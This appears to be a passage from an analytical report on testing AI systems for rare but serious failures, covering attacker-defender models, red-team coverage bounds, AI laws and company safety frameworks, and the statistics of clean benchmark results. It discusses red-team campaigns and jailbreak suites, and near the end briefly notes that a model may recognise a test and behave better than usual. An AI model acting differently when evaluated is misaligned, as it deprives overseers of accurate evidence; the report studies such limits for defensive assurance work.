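Suppose the defender starts with $m=1$ and $\mu=1$, can spend only on more discovery, and loses 8 for each month a breach lasts. Majumdar and Chavan use these values in their calculations. The table compares three plans at three prices for raising $m$ by one unit. Each total is the spending plus the expected loss.

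| Plan | Chance of a breach | Total if a unit costs 0.5 | Total if it costs 1.5 | Total if it costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy nothing ($m=1$) | 50% | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Buy some ($m=1.78$) | 33% | 3.06 | 3.83 | 5.00 |
| Deter completely ($m=4$) | 0% | 1.50 | 4.50 | 9.00 |

With these numbers, the defender should buy enough testing to make the attacker give up if the price of testing is 1 or less, and no additional testing if it is 2 or more. At a price of 1.5, full deterrence would cost 4.5 to prevent an expected loss of 4, so the defender should buy a little testing and accept a one-in-three chance of a breach.

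A defender who can also buy faster repair can do better. If discovery costs 1.5 per unit and repair costs 2, the best plan is to raise $m$ to 1.09 and $\mu$ to 1.63. The chance of a breach is still one in three, but breaches are shorter, so the total falls from 3.83 to 3.03. A company that counted only breaches would see no benefit from its spending on repair.

Repair matters even more when attacks are cheap. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's calculations, which uses different prices for discovery and repair, searching costs the attacker an eighth of the standard amount. The defender should then spend all the additional money on repair and none on extra discovery. This lowers the total from 6.57, the best possible with discovery alone, to 4.10. AI may be making attacks cheaper in this way, but it can also help testers. If it doubles both the attacker's productivity $r$ and the testers' rate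 $m$, the ratio $m\mu/\theta$ and the chance of a breach stay the same.

Majumdar and Chavan describe their parameters as illustrative. Their simulations closely matched the formulas but used the same assumptions, so the match checks the algebra, not whether the model describes real attackers. To apply the results, a developer would have to estimate how quickly her testers and her opponents would each find the same weakness.

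### An attacker who wants success badly enough

If access is worth a hundred times as much to the attacker, $\theta$ rises from 4 to 400. With $m=1$ and $\mu=1$, the chance of a breach is then 95%. Raising $m$ to 4, which stopped the ordinary attacker, lowers it only to 90%. Without faster repair, the defender would need $m=400$ to deter this attacker.

If the defender still loses only 8 per month, she should buy no extra discovery at any price above 0.2. She would do less testing against the determined attacker than against the ordinary one, because he would match almost any effort she could afford. But faster repair is worth slightly more to her than before.

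Her best plan changes if she also has more to lose. If a month of access costs her 800, complete deterrence is again worth buying at any price up to 1. At a price of 0.5, it would cost about 200 and prevent an expected loss of 760. Her choice depends on how large her loss is relative to $\theta$. A catastrophe that brings the attacker only a modest profit is worth deterring at almost any price. If he wants the catastrophe itself, however, the cost of deterrence rises along with her loss.

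The case for giving up on discovery also relies on the assumption that an attacker can buy unlimited search at a constant price. With $\theta=400$ and $m=1$, he searches 19 times as fast as the ordinary attacker. Even a government may not have enough skilled people for that. If his search rate is capped at 5, raising $m$ from 1 to 4 lowers the chance of a breach from 83% to 56%, compared with a drop from 95% to 90% without the cap.

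### How long it takes to find everything

The race concerns a single weakness, but an AI system has many. Majumdar and Chavan therefore also ask how long repeated testing takes to clear a whole list of attacks. They group the attacks into families, each of which a single repair can block. Let $\eta_i$ be the lowest chance, in any round of testing, that testers find a member of family $i$ while it remains open. Then the expected number of rounds until every family is closed satisfies

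$$E[T]\le\sum_i\frac{1}{\eta_i}$$

If testers have at least an $\eta$ chance of finding a family in each round, they need at most $1/\eta$ rounds on average to find it. The time needed to find every family on the list can't exceed the sum of these waits.

Suppose there are nine families with $\eta=0.1$ and one with $\eta=0.001$. The bound is $9\times10+1{,}000=1{,}090$ rounds, and the rare family accounts for 1,000 of them. If these are the exact chances, the testers will almost certainly have closed all nine common families after 100 rounds, but the rare one has a 90% chance of still being open. Doubling the chance of finding each common family would cut the bound by 45 rounds, while doubling it for the rare family would cut 500.

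That is a reason to search in unusual places only if the rare family matters. The bound counts all families equally, whether they lead to rude answers or stolen models, and it doesn't show whether an attacker would find the rare one. Suppose a discovery rate of 0.1 is just enough to deter attacks on a common family. If the attacker can find the rare family as easily as a common one, the formula for the race gives a 90% chance of a breach. If the rare family is a hundred times harder to find for the attacker as well as the testers, the attacker gives up. The dangerous weaknesses are therefore the ones that testers' methods tend to miss but an attacker's methods tend to find.

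The theorem assumes that repairs work, that updates preserve them, and that testers have some chance of finding each family. If a repair works only half the time, the bound doubles, provided failed repairs do no damage. The number of attacks each repair blocks matters more. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks in ten families of 100, and testers try one attack at random in each round. On average, they need about 29 rounds to block every attack if each repair blocks a whole family, but about 7,500 if it blocks only the attack they found.

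Losing old repairs is worse than slow progress, because the testers may never finish. If each update has a 1% chance of reopening a closed family, then in the long run a common family is open about 9% of the time and the rare one about 91%. Majumdar and Chavan suggest keeping a growing collection of past attacks and harmless requests, and accepting an update only if it blocks all the attacks and none of the harmless requests. This would catch a reopened weakness if one of the saved attacks triggers it.

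The condition that testers can find every family is the hardest to check. If none of a company's methods can find a family, its $\eta$ is zero and the bound is infinite. Having a suitable method isn't enough if the company gradually stops using it. Suppose only human experts can spot a certain family, with a 10% chance in the first round, and the company halves that chance every round by giving them less time. The experts then have an 81% chance of never finding it.

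### Learning from attacks instead of predicting them

A company can also learn about a weakness when someone exploits it. Incident reports help prevent a repeat, but Majumdar and Chavan note that their guarantee doesn't cover the initial harm. If that harm is tolerable, waiting for attacks may be a reasonable policy.

*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) compares a defender who only reacts with one who plans ahead. In its model, an attacker moves through a system in steps, such as from a web server to the database behind it. The defender divides a fixed budget among the steps, and spending more on a step makes it more expensive for the attacker. The defender who plans ahead knows every step from the start but must choose one division of the budget and keep it. The defender who reacts learns that a step exists only when the attacker uses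 it.

After each attack, the reactive defender moves some money towards the steps the attacker used. For example, if each attack doubles a step's weight, a step used three times gets four times as much money as an equally defensible step used once. The actual rule becomes less sensitive to each attack as the record of attacks grows, so the defender doesn't overreact to the latest one.

Barth and colleagues proved that the attacker's average profit against this defender approaches his average profit against the best fixed plan. For a system with ten steps that are equally easy to defend, the gap is at most 14% of the defence budget per attack after 100 attacks, and about 1% after 10,000. The result holds even if the attacker knows the defender's method and behaves irrationally.

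Reacting can even work better than planning. Suppose a company finds five equally severe weaknesses and divides its money equally among them, but criminals know about only one. A defender who watches the attacks will put more money into the weakness the criminals use. She also doesn't need to estimate what the attacker wants, which the developer in the earlier examples struggled to do.

Defenders have another reason to react to attacks when they come in bursts. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, extended Gordon and Loeb's model so that each attack temporarily makes further attacks more likely. In one simulation, an attack set off 0.6 further attacks on average. They calculated that a defender who adjusts spending as attacks arrive does significantly better than one with a static plan.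 The assumption that attacks cluster makes this result unsurprising, but they cite several studies that found such clustering in real data.

Barth and colleagues assume that no single attack is catastrophic, that the defender can move her budget freely, and that she can observe how each attack worked. The last assumption is more realistic for a company that can see its chatbot's conversations than for one whose files a spy has secretly copied. An AI developer may also find it hard to move its budget, since someone who tests for fraud can't immediately take over testing for biological hazards.

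### Losses with no next round

The result about reactive defence does not hold when the defender can't recover from a loss. Barth and colleagues acknowledge that after a catastrophic attack, there is no later round in which to use what the defender has learned. Their method puts no money into a step until someone has used it, so the budget does not protect a new route against its first attack. For the first five attacks in the ten-step example, the bound on the gap is larger than the whole budget, so it guarantees nothing.

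Even a long record wouldn't solve the problem, because the proof compares both defenders on the same list of attacks. The attacker's rewards cancel out, so the comparison measures only the difference in his costs, not the harm to the defender. A defence that allowed one disaster in 10,000 attacks could still come within 1% of the best fixed plan by this measure.

Gordon and Loeb explicitly exclude catastrophic losses from their model. They assume a firm that considers only its average loss, so it is indifferent between losing $1 for certain and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 million. They consider this assumption unrealistic when the loss could be catastrophic, since most decision makers would pay extra to avoid the gamble.

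Majumdar and Chavan's race needs a different change, because it measures harm by how long a breach lasts. A thief who has copied an AI model keeps the copy after the developer closes the hole. If he gains a single sum $V$ when he succeeds, the condition for deterrence becomes $m\ge Vr/c$. This condition doesn't include the repair rate, so the developer can no longer rely on faster repair instead of finding the weakness first.

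The defender can still learn about weaknesses without losing the model. An intruder who enters the network but fails to reach the model reveals part of a route, which the defender can strengthen before anyone gets further. A tester who reaches the model in an exercise reveals a whole route. But if the defender learns only from exercises, her defences adapt to the testers' habits, and the attacker may have different ones.

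## What laws and company frameworks require for rare but serious events

A rare but serious event has a very low or unknown probability and does extreme harm, such as killing many people. A developer may never recover from one, and most victims will have had no say in how she divided her testing budget. The European Union, California and New York have therefore passed laws that require developers to look for such events. The largest AI companies also have their own rules, some of which are older than the laws.

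### Three laws

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable models on the European market. Their providers must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and assess and mitigate the systemic risks. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

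The Act gives little detail on how to carry them out. Independent experts drafted a voluntary Code of Practice that fills in the details, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the relevant companies have signed the Code. Meta refused to sign in 2025 but is still bound by the Act, so it has to show that it complies in some other way.

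California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). In December 2025, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act after the legislature agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments make the Act similar to California's law. They also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

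| | EU AI Act, Article 55 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Computing used in training | More than $10^{25}$ operations (a presumption) | More than $10^{26}$ operations | More than $10^{26}$ operations |
| Companies with the fullest duties | Any provider of such a model | Revenue above $500 million a year | Revenue above $500 million a year |
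| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Main duty | Evaluate and mitigate | Publish a safety framework, follow it and disclose results | Publish a safety framework and report incidents |

For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum European fine is $600 million. California's maximum fine for one violation is less than the company's revenue for half an hour. The European Commission can also demand access to a model and ask the company to withdraw it.

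The European threshold may soon cover far more companies than its drafters expected. The Code's chairs assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, but they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass $10^{25}$ operations within a few years.

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules, so the state's requirements could also grow without a new statute. According to IRMI, a publisher of insurance guidance, the Act covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. That presumably includes any chatbot that New Yorkers can use.

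### How likely a danger has to be

The AI Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, so a developer might expect to be able to ignore a danger that is improbable enough. For four dangers, the Code rules this out:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- manipulation of large populations or powerful decision makers.

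Companies that sign the Code must identify all four as risks of every model it covers before they estimate probabilities. A developer who thinks her model wouldn't help anyone build a nuclear weapon must still list that risk, but she may examine it less closely because the Code makes scrutiny proportional to risk. Any other danger qualifies only if it is specific to the most capable models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Irreversibility counts in favour of including a danger but isn't enough by itself.

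The drafters judged once, for all companies, that these four dangers were plausible enough to look into, so even in Europe severity alone doesn't determine which dangers companies must investigate.

California's legislators left that judgement open. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The model must also do one of three things in the incident: give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. The law requires both the harm and the conduct, although Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*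 lists them as alternatives.

The single-incident rule excludes large harms made up of many small incidents. If a fraudster used a model to take $1,000 from each of two million people, the damage would total $2 billion, but a court would probably count two million incidents. The law also excludes information that anyone could find in much the same form without an AI model. Critics of jailbreak research have also asked for model outputs to be compared with what people could find without a model.

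The definition doesn't say how probable a "foreseeable and material" risk has to be. It is broader than an earlier version of New York's bill, which, the Future of Privacy Forum notes, required harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. A disaster with a one in 500 chance of happening each year is foreseeable but not probable, so the earlier test would have exempted it, along with almost every other rare but serious event.

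American environmental law offers a precedent for a middle course. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, which advises the president, told federal agencies to analyse the worst case whenever they couldn't determine a project's effects. It dropped the requirement in 1986 because speculation about worst cases could go on endlessly. Under the replacement rule, "reasonably foreseeable" effects included unlikely catastrophes if credible scientific evidence supported the analysis. The council withdrew its regulations in 2025, and they never bound anyone interpreting SB 53, but they show that a law can require a credible explanation of how a disaster would happen without setting a minimum probability.

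### Evaluating, mitigating or only disclosing

Under the Code, a company works through each danger in the same order before it releases a model:

1. It writes scenarios of how the danger could come about.
2. It gathers outside information and tests the model.
3. It estimates the probability and severity of the harm, in numbers or in words such as "moderate".
4. It compares the model with levels of capability that it has fixed beforehand. At least one level must lie beyond what the model has reached, and the company must leave a safety margin in case its tests underrated the model.
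5. If the risk is not acceptable, it holds the model back or restricts it, adds safeguards and starts again.

Models of attackers still matter in the second step of this procedure, because the testers must be at least as good at getting dangerous work out of the model as the people in the scenario would be. The Code calls for access to the version with the fewest safeguards and suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no more dangerous than an earlier one or the company has searched and found nobody qualified.

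CSET calls the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models. But each company decides how much risk is acceptable. It has to justify its limit to the Commission's AI Office, which could reject the reasoning, though the Code gives no numerical limit to compare the company's with.

California's law sets no minimum amount of testing. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risks, mitigates them and uses outside evaluators, and then follow it. When it releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its assessments and their results. A company that promised very little testing and did only that much would comply. The state can fine a company for violating its framework or making false statements about catastrophic risks. According to the law firm Davis Polk, New York also requires developers to publish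 how they set their thresholds for catastrophic risk.

An earlier and stronger California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms. Newsom vetoed it in 2024, partly because a law that covered only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53 was milder, but TechNet, an industry group, opposed it unless the legislature amended it, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

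### What the companies have promised

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) commits the company to tracking a danger only if it passes five tests. The harm must be plausible, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI must also be able to measure the capability involved. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 200 people would therefore be a catastrophe under California's law but would not meet OpenAI's threshold for severe harm.

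Measurability is the odd criterion, because a danger can be just as serious when nobody knows how to measure it. OpenAI put nuclear and radiological weapons in a second group for further research, whereas a company that has signed the Code must assess them for every model. For the dangers it tracks (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself), OpenAI promised to evaluate its models and add safeguards before releasing any with a "High" capability. At the "Critical" level, safeguards must also cover development.

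The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework starts from the foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm. For each, the company identifies the minimum capability a model would need, then regularly tests its models for signs that they are approaching that level. The framework therefore requires a plausible path to severe harm but sets no minimum probability for it.

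Anthropic used to promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it would pause if it lacked the safeguards that a dangerous capability required. In May 2025 it gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards because it could not rule out through testing that the model would help people with basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction, though it had not concluded that the model could. A company that acts on risks it can't rule out has a strong reason to test well, since a convincing test might spare it an expensive safeguard.

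Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped the promise to pause from version 3.0 of its policy, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

Each company has a sensible reason to make its promise depend on what its competitors do. A developer that stops alone bears all the losses, and another company's model may create the same danger anyway. But if every company's promise depends on the others', one careless company can release them all. A law that binds all the competitors avoids this problem, as Europe's does for models on its market. California's law avoids it only in part, because a company may weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within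 30 days.

### The attacker a nuclear plant must withstand

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has dealt with a similar problem since the 1970s. Nobody can calculate the chance that terrorists will storm a given reactor, and a plant's owner would be tempted to assume they never will. The commission therefore defines in its rules a "design basis threat", the attacker that every plant must be able to defeat.

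The 2007 version describes a group of well-trained attackers who are willing to die and may have help from an employee. They may arrive by land or water and use automatic weapons, explosives, a vehicle bomb or a cyberattack. The commission keeps the number of attackers secret. At least once every three years, a mock force attacks each plant to test whether the guards can stop it.

The rule sets the required level of protection regardless of how likely an attack seems, so an owner can't dismiss guards because an attack seems improbable, nor can a critic demand protection against an army. The security games described earlier suggest a weakness, though, because an attacker who knows the standard has a reason to exceed it. Keeping the numbers secret helps, but it can't hide which types of attack the standard leaves out. In 2007, for instance, the commission declined to add a deliberate airliner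 crash and left that threat to airlines and the armed forces.

Two years later it began requiring designers of new reactors to assess what the crash of a large airliner would do and to include features that keep the fuel cooled or the containment building intact. It still doesn't require guards to be able to shoot down aeroplanes.

US federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must study the environmental effects of a terrorist attack. The commission refused to do so for a planned used-fuel store at Diablo Canyon in California, partly because it could not estimate the probability of an attack. In 2006 one court ruled that the refusal was unreasonable, since an agency can examine likely methods of attack and their effects without estimating that probability. In 2009 another court sided with the commission in a New Jersey case, mainly because it found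 the link between renewing a reactor's licence and a terrorist attack too weak to require such a study.

The glossary of the Code of Practice, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, describes an outside attacker who doesn't work for a state as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They have good equipment but no prior access to the company. Companies have to plan their security against such a group, insiders and any other attackers they expect.

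That description covers theft of a model, not its misuse, and it leaves companies to decide whether to expect a foreign intelligence service. In the earlier example, such a service defeated a plan made for ordinary criminals. Unlike the nuclear commission, the drafters also published the attacker's budget, so a thief with €2 million knows that a company may not have prepared for him.

The value of a fixed attacker also depends on the process that sets it. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the nuclear commission had revised its standard. The commission's staff had dropped some weapons from their draft after the industry objected. The auditors found that this made it appear that the commission had considered what plants could reasonably defend against, rather than what terrorists might do.

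### Why require companies to look

The economic argument starts from the fact that a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $20 billion releases a model that has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $100 million a year, but the company's share of it is only $2 million. If an evaluation costs $10 million and leads to a repair that halves the danger, it prevents $50 million of expected harm but saves the company only $1 million, so a company that considered only its own finances would not buy it.

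The economist Steven Shavell argued in the 1980s that liability works badly when the harm can exceed what the injurer owns, and that safety rules then have an advantage. Frequent harms such as fraud fall on outsiders just as rare ones do, but fraud victims can complain, sue or switch to another product while the company is still in business.

Irreversible harm strengthens the case for testing early. Suppose a hidden fault does 5 units of harm a month. If the company runs the model on its own computers and can withdraw it after one month, a test that finds the fault before release prevents 5 units of harm. If the company lets people download the model, nobody can recall the copies, and the fault does 600 units of harm over ten years. The same test then prevents 120 times as much harm.

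Rare disasters also leave few records, so a defender who only reacts has nothing to learn from until the first one happens. Near misses could provide some of the missing evidence, and the Code requires companies to consider them when they list their risks. California's reporting rules are weaker on near misses, because a developer must report the theft of a model only if it leads to death or injury. A thief could therefore keep a stolen copy for a year without the state finding out.

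### Objections and replies

In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors objected that talk of hypothetical dangers draws attention away from harms that AI companies already cause, such as the exploitation of workers. Testing effort can also shift away from present harms. One round of the Code's suggested testing for each of its four dangers takes 80 team-days, not counting repeat tests or outside testers. Those days could instead go to testing for fraud. Americans reported $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime to the FBI in 2024, though most of that had nothing to do with AI.

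In a 2025 study, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from present harms. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, headlines about AI destroying humanity made readers worry more about that risk, but did not make them worry less about present harms such as bias. Tests do compete for company budgets, because computing time spent on one can't be used for another. Some of the work doesn't compete directly, though. A biologist who checks whether a model helps people grow a virus would not otherwise have worked on invoice fraud. The Code also lets companies skip repeated work when a new model is no more capable than one they have already assessed.

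The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a different worry in 2002. He argued that when an outcome arouses strong feelings, people focus on how bad it is and almost ignore how likely it is, a tendency he called probability neglect. In one experiment he relied on, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock or the loss of $20.

| | To avoid a 1% chance | To avoid a 99% chance |
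|---|---|---|
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |
| Loss of $20 | $1 | $18 |

People valued avoiding the loss of money roughly in proportion to its probability, but making the shock 99 times as likely raised the value they placed on avoiding it by less than half. Legislators who have just heard about engineered plagues may well give probability similarly little weight, and so may voters.

But people also underreact to unlikely losses. When Gary McClelland, William Schulze and Don Coursey sold insurance against such losses in a laboratory in 1993, some people offered far more than the expected loss and many offered nothing. A company with a product to release is more likely to act like the people who offered nothing. Sunstein himself later argued that governments should pay extra to avoid catastrophic and irreversible harms, as long as they also count the costs of precaution. A duty to evaluate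 fits that advice better than a ban does, because evaluation produces information about probability, and the Code requires a probability estimate for every danger on its list. The objection applies more strongly to rules that impose costly safeguards based only on a frightening scenario.

The objection that a duty to test encourages box-ticking is harder to answer. A company can run an easy test, record no failures and file a long report. If its managers then believe the model is safe, the duty has made matters worse. The strength of the evidence from a test without failures depends on the test's design, which a regulator may find hard to judge from a summary.

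The nuclear commission tested security by staging mock attacks. In the 1990s these exercises revealed serious weaknesses at nearly half the plants they covered, even though the owners knew the dates months ahead. The plants' written security plans had not revealed those weaknesses. The nearest equivalent in the Code is a requirement for open-ended testing, in which evaluators look for behaviour nobody has specified in advance. Companies must also give some independent evaluators free access after release. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. California protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

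These measures need officials who can tell a serious test from a poor one. In their statement on the Code, the chairs urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people, recruit faster and pay technical staff far more than usual. They cited the UK AI Security Institute as the model. It has hired experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, although it has no regulation to enforce.

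## What a test can show about a rare event

A company that looks for a rare disaster, as the EU's Code of Practice requires, will usually find nothing. How much this null result shows depends mainly on how many failures the testers should have expected to see.

Suppose a model fails on a fraction $p$ of requests, and testers try $n$ independent requests. The chance that they see no failure is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5%:

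$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a model passes all n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, where the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,000 clean trials, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the model fails on less than 0.3% of requests like those tested. To lower the bound to one in a million, they need about 3 million clean trials. If the model fails once in those 3 million trials, the bound rises to about 1.6 in a million.

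At a billion requests a day, a failure rate of 0.3% would mean 3 million failures a day. The bound also covers only how often the model fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) points out that a clean record limits the total risk only if the testers also know how much harm a failure would do.

### How far a null result should change a belief

An evidence ratio compares how well two hypotheses predict a result. A model that never fails is certain to pass 1,000 trials, while a model that fails 1% of the time has about a 0.004% chance of passing them all. Passing all 1,000 therefore favours "never fails" over a 1% failure rate by about 23,000 to 1. But a model that fails once in a million requests would pass them all 99.9% of the time, so the ratio for "never fails" over that failure rate is only 1.001 to 1. A developer who thought beforehand that her model had a 10% chance of having this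 one-in-a-million fault should lower that estimate only to 9.99%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives a general limit from this, called the evidential ceiling of a test. It is the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between elevated and acceptable risk on a fixed testing budget. The strongest evidence for acceptable risk is a null result from the largest test the budget allows, so the evidence ratio of that result is the ceiling in that direction.

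Let $p$ be the failure rate under elevated risk and $rp$ the rate under acceptable risk, where $r$ is less than 1. A clean result multiplies the odds of elevated risk by

$$\Lambda=\left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^n\approx e^{-np(1-r)}$$

The exponent is the difference between the numbers of failures that the two hypotheses predict. If they predict nearly the same number, the result can't separate them. To cut the odds to a fraction $\tau$ of what they were, testers need about $-\ln\tau/(p(1-r))$ clean trials. Kaur mostly sets $r$ to one half, because safety reports most often claim to have halved a failure rate. That gives these sample sizes:

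| Effect of a clean result on the odds of elevated risk | Rate of 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves them | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Cuts them to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cuts them to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Distinguishing a failure rate from half that rate takes about twice as many trials as distinguishing it from zero. In both cases, a failure that is ten times rarer requires ten times as many trials.

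Kaur assumes that nobody can run more than 100,000 independent trials. With that many, a clean result can't even halve the odds if the elevated rate is below about one in 72,000. This limit depends on the number of trials, although Kaur calls it an impossibility theorem. With ten million independent trials, it would move to about one in 7 million.

How bad a mistake would be determines how far the odds should fall. A regulator who considers a wrongful release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts from even odds, should require the testing in the last row of the table. If the release were a million times as bad as the delay, the requirement at a rate of one in 1,000 would rise from 9,204 trials to about 27,600. Making the mistake 10,000 times worse only triples the testing, so rare disasters are hard to test for mostly because they are rare.

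Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. With 520 prompts and a suspected failure rate of 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence (measured by the logarithm of the ratio). At that rate, testers would expect about five failures, so seeing only one is also evidence for the lower rate. For rarer failures, a single failure is the stronger evidence. At a suspected rate of one in 10,000, it carries about 26 times as much evidence as a clean result, and it refutes the claim that the model never fails.

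### Eight test suites

Kaur applied these formulas to eight published test suites. The table covers the five for which the paper gives exact sizes and shows how often a model with a given failure rate would complete each suite without a failure.

| Suite | Prompts | Clean if the model fails 1 in 100 | Clean if 1 in 1,000 | Clean if 1 in 10,000 | 95% bound after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
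| XSTest | 250 | 8.1% | 77.9% | 97.5% | 1.19% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 4.3% | 73.1% | 96.9% | 0.95% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 1.8% | 67.0% | 96.1% | 0.75% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.5% | 59.4% | 94.9% | 0.57% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | almost never | 12.2% | 81.1% | 0.14% |

Seven of the eight suites are large enough for testers to catch a 1% failure rate at least 95% of the time, but none is large enough to do that for a 0.1% rate. Comparing two models takes more prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model fails half as often as an old one that failed 1% of the time, testers need about 3,700 prompts for each model. With the suites' actual sizes, that chance ranges from 15% to 59%.

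Kaur took only the number of prompts from each suite and assumed the failure rates, so the audit assesses the suites' size, not their quality. Two of the suites don't directly measure harmful answers, since XSTest checks whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests and SafetyBench uses multiple-choice questions.

A test probably shows less than the table suggests, because test prompts are not independent. Writers often produce them from templates, and a model that refuses one version tends to refuse the others. If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between answers within a group, they would provide about as much information as 274 independent prompts.

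Published results can also be unclear about what the testers counted. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined reports of zero or near-zero failures from several developers. OpenAI repeated a single task for one result, Anthropic counted tasks with 30 attempts at each, and a Gemini report allowed 5 to 30 attempts depending on difficulty. None of these counts can simply be used as $n$ in the formula. A "0%" reported without counts is even less useful because it may have been rounded down from 0.4%.

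### When someone is looking for the failure

An average failure rate describes requests drawn at random from some source, such as last month's users, but an attacker chooses his requests deliberately. Suppose only one in ten million prompts makes the e-mail assistant give away private files. Ordinary users will rarely find one, and even a test with a million prompts will probably find none. But a criminal who finds one can sell it to others or send it again and again himself, and for him the failure rate is close to 100%.

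Kaur makes the same point formally. A test that finds no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate only for the kind of prompts in the test. Without some assumption about how those prompts resemble later ones, the later failure rate could be anything. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. However, the queries came from ordinary use, and the benchmarks may be closer to real attacks. Kaur knew of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

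When the risk comes from an attacker, the useful quantity is the chance that a whole search succeeds. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, suggests treating a red team as a process that produces inputs and asking how often that process would find a catastrophic one. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply, has then carried out one trial. If twenty independent experts all fail, the 95% upper bound on the next one's chance of success is still about 14%. That bound applies only to attackers who search no better than the experts did, and the center warns that some users may spend more on the search than the developer's testers.

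A whole search can still provide far more evidence than a single prompt. Kaur compares how often a testing procedure succeeds against a dangerous model with how often it succeeds against an acceptable one. A wider gap makes a null result stronger evidence. The percentages in this table are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements.

| Procedure that found nothing | Success rate if the model is dangerous | Success rate if it is acceptable | Evidence ratio in favour of "acceptable" |
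|---|---|---|---|
| 520 fixed prompts | 0.1% per prompt | 0.05% per prompt | 1.3 to 1 |
| One campaign that discriminates well | 90% | 10% | 9 to 1 |
| One campaign that discriminates badly | 90% | 85% | 1.5 to 1 |
| Five campaigns that discriminate badly | 90% each | 85% each | 7.6 to 1 |

Both kinds of campaign would break a dangerous model 90% of the time, so they would look equally good if a team reported only its attack success rate. Yet five failures found by the second kind are weaker evidence that a model is dangerous than one failure found by the first. A campaign might succeed against an acceptable model because its judges count any answer on an alarming topic as harmful, even one that anyone could find in a textbook.

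Testers can measure the first success rate by running their procedure on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. The second rate is harder to measure because someone first has to decide that a model is acceptable. Both measurements are also misleading if the model recognises the test and behaves better than usual.

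### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

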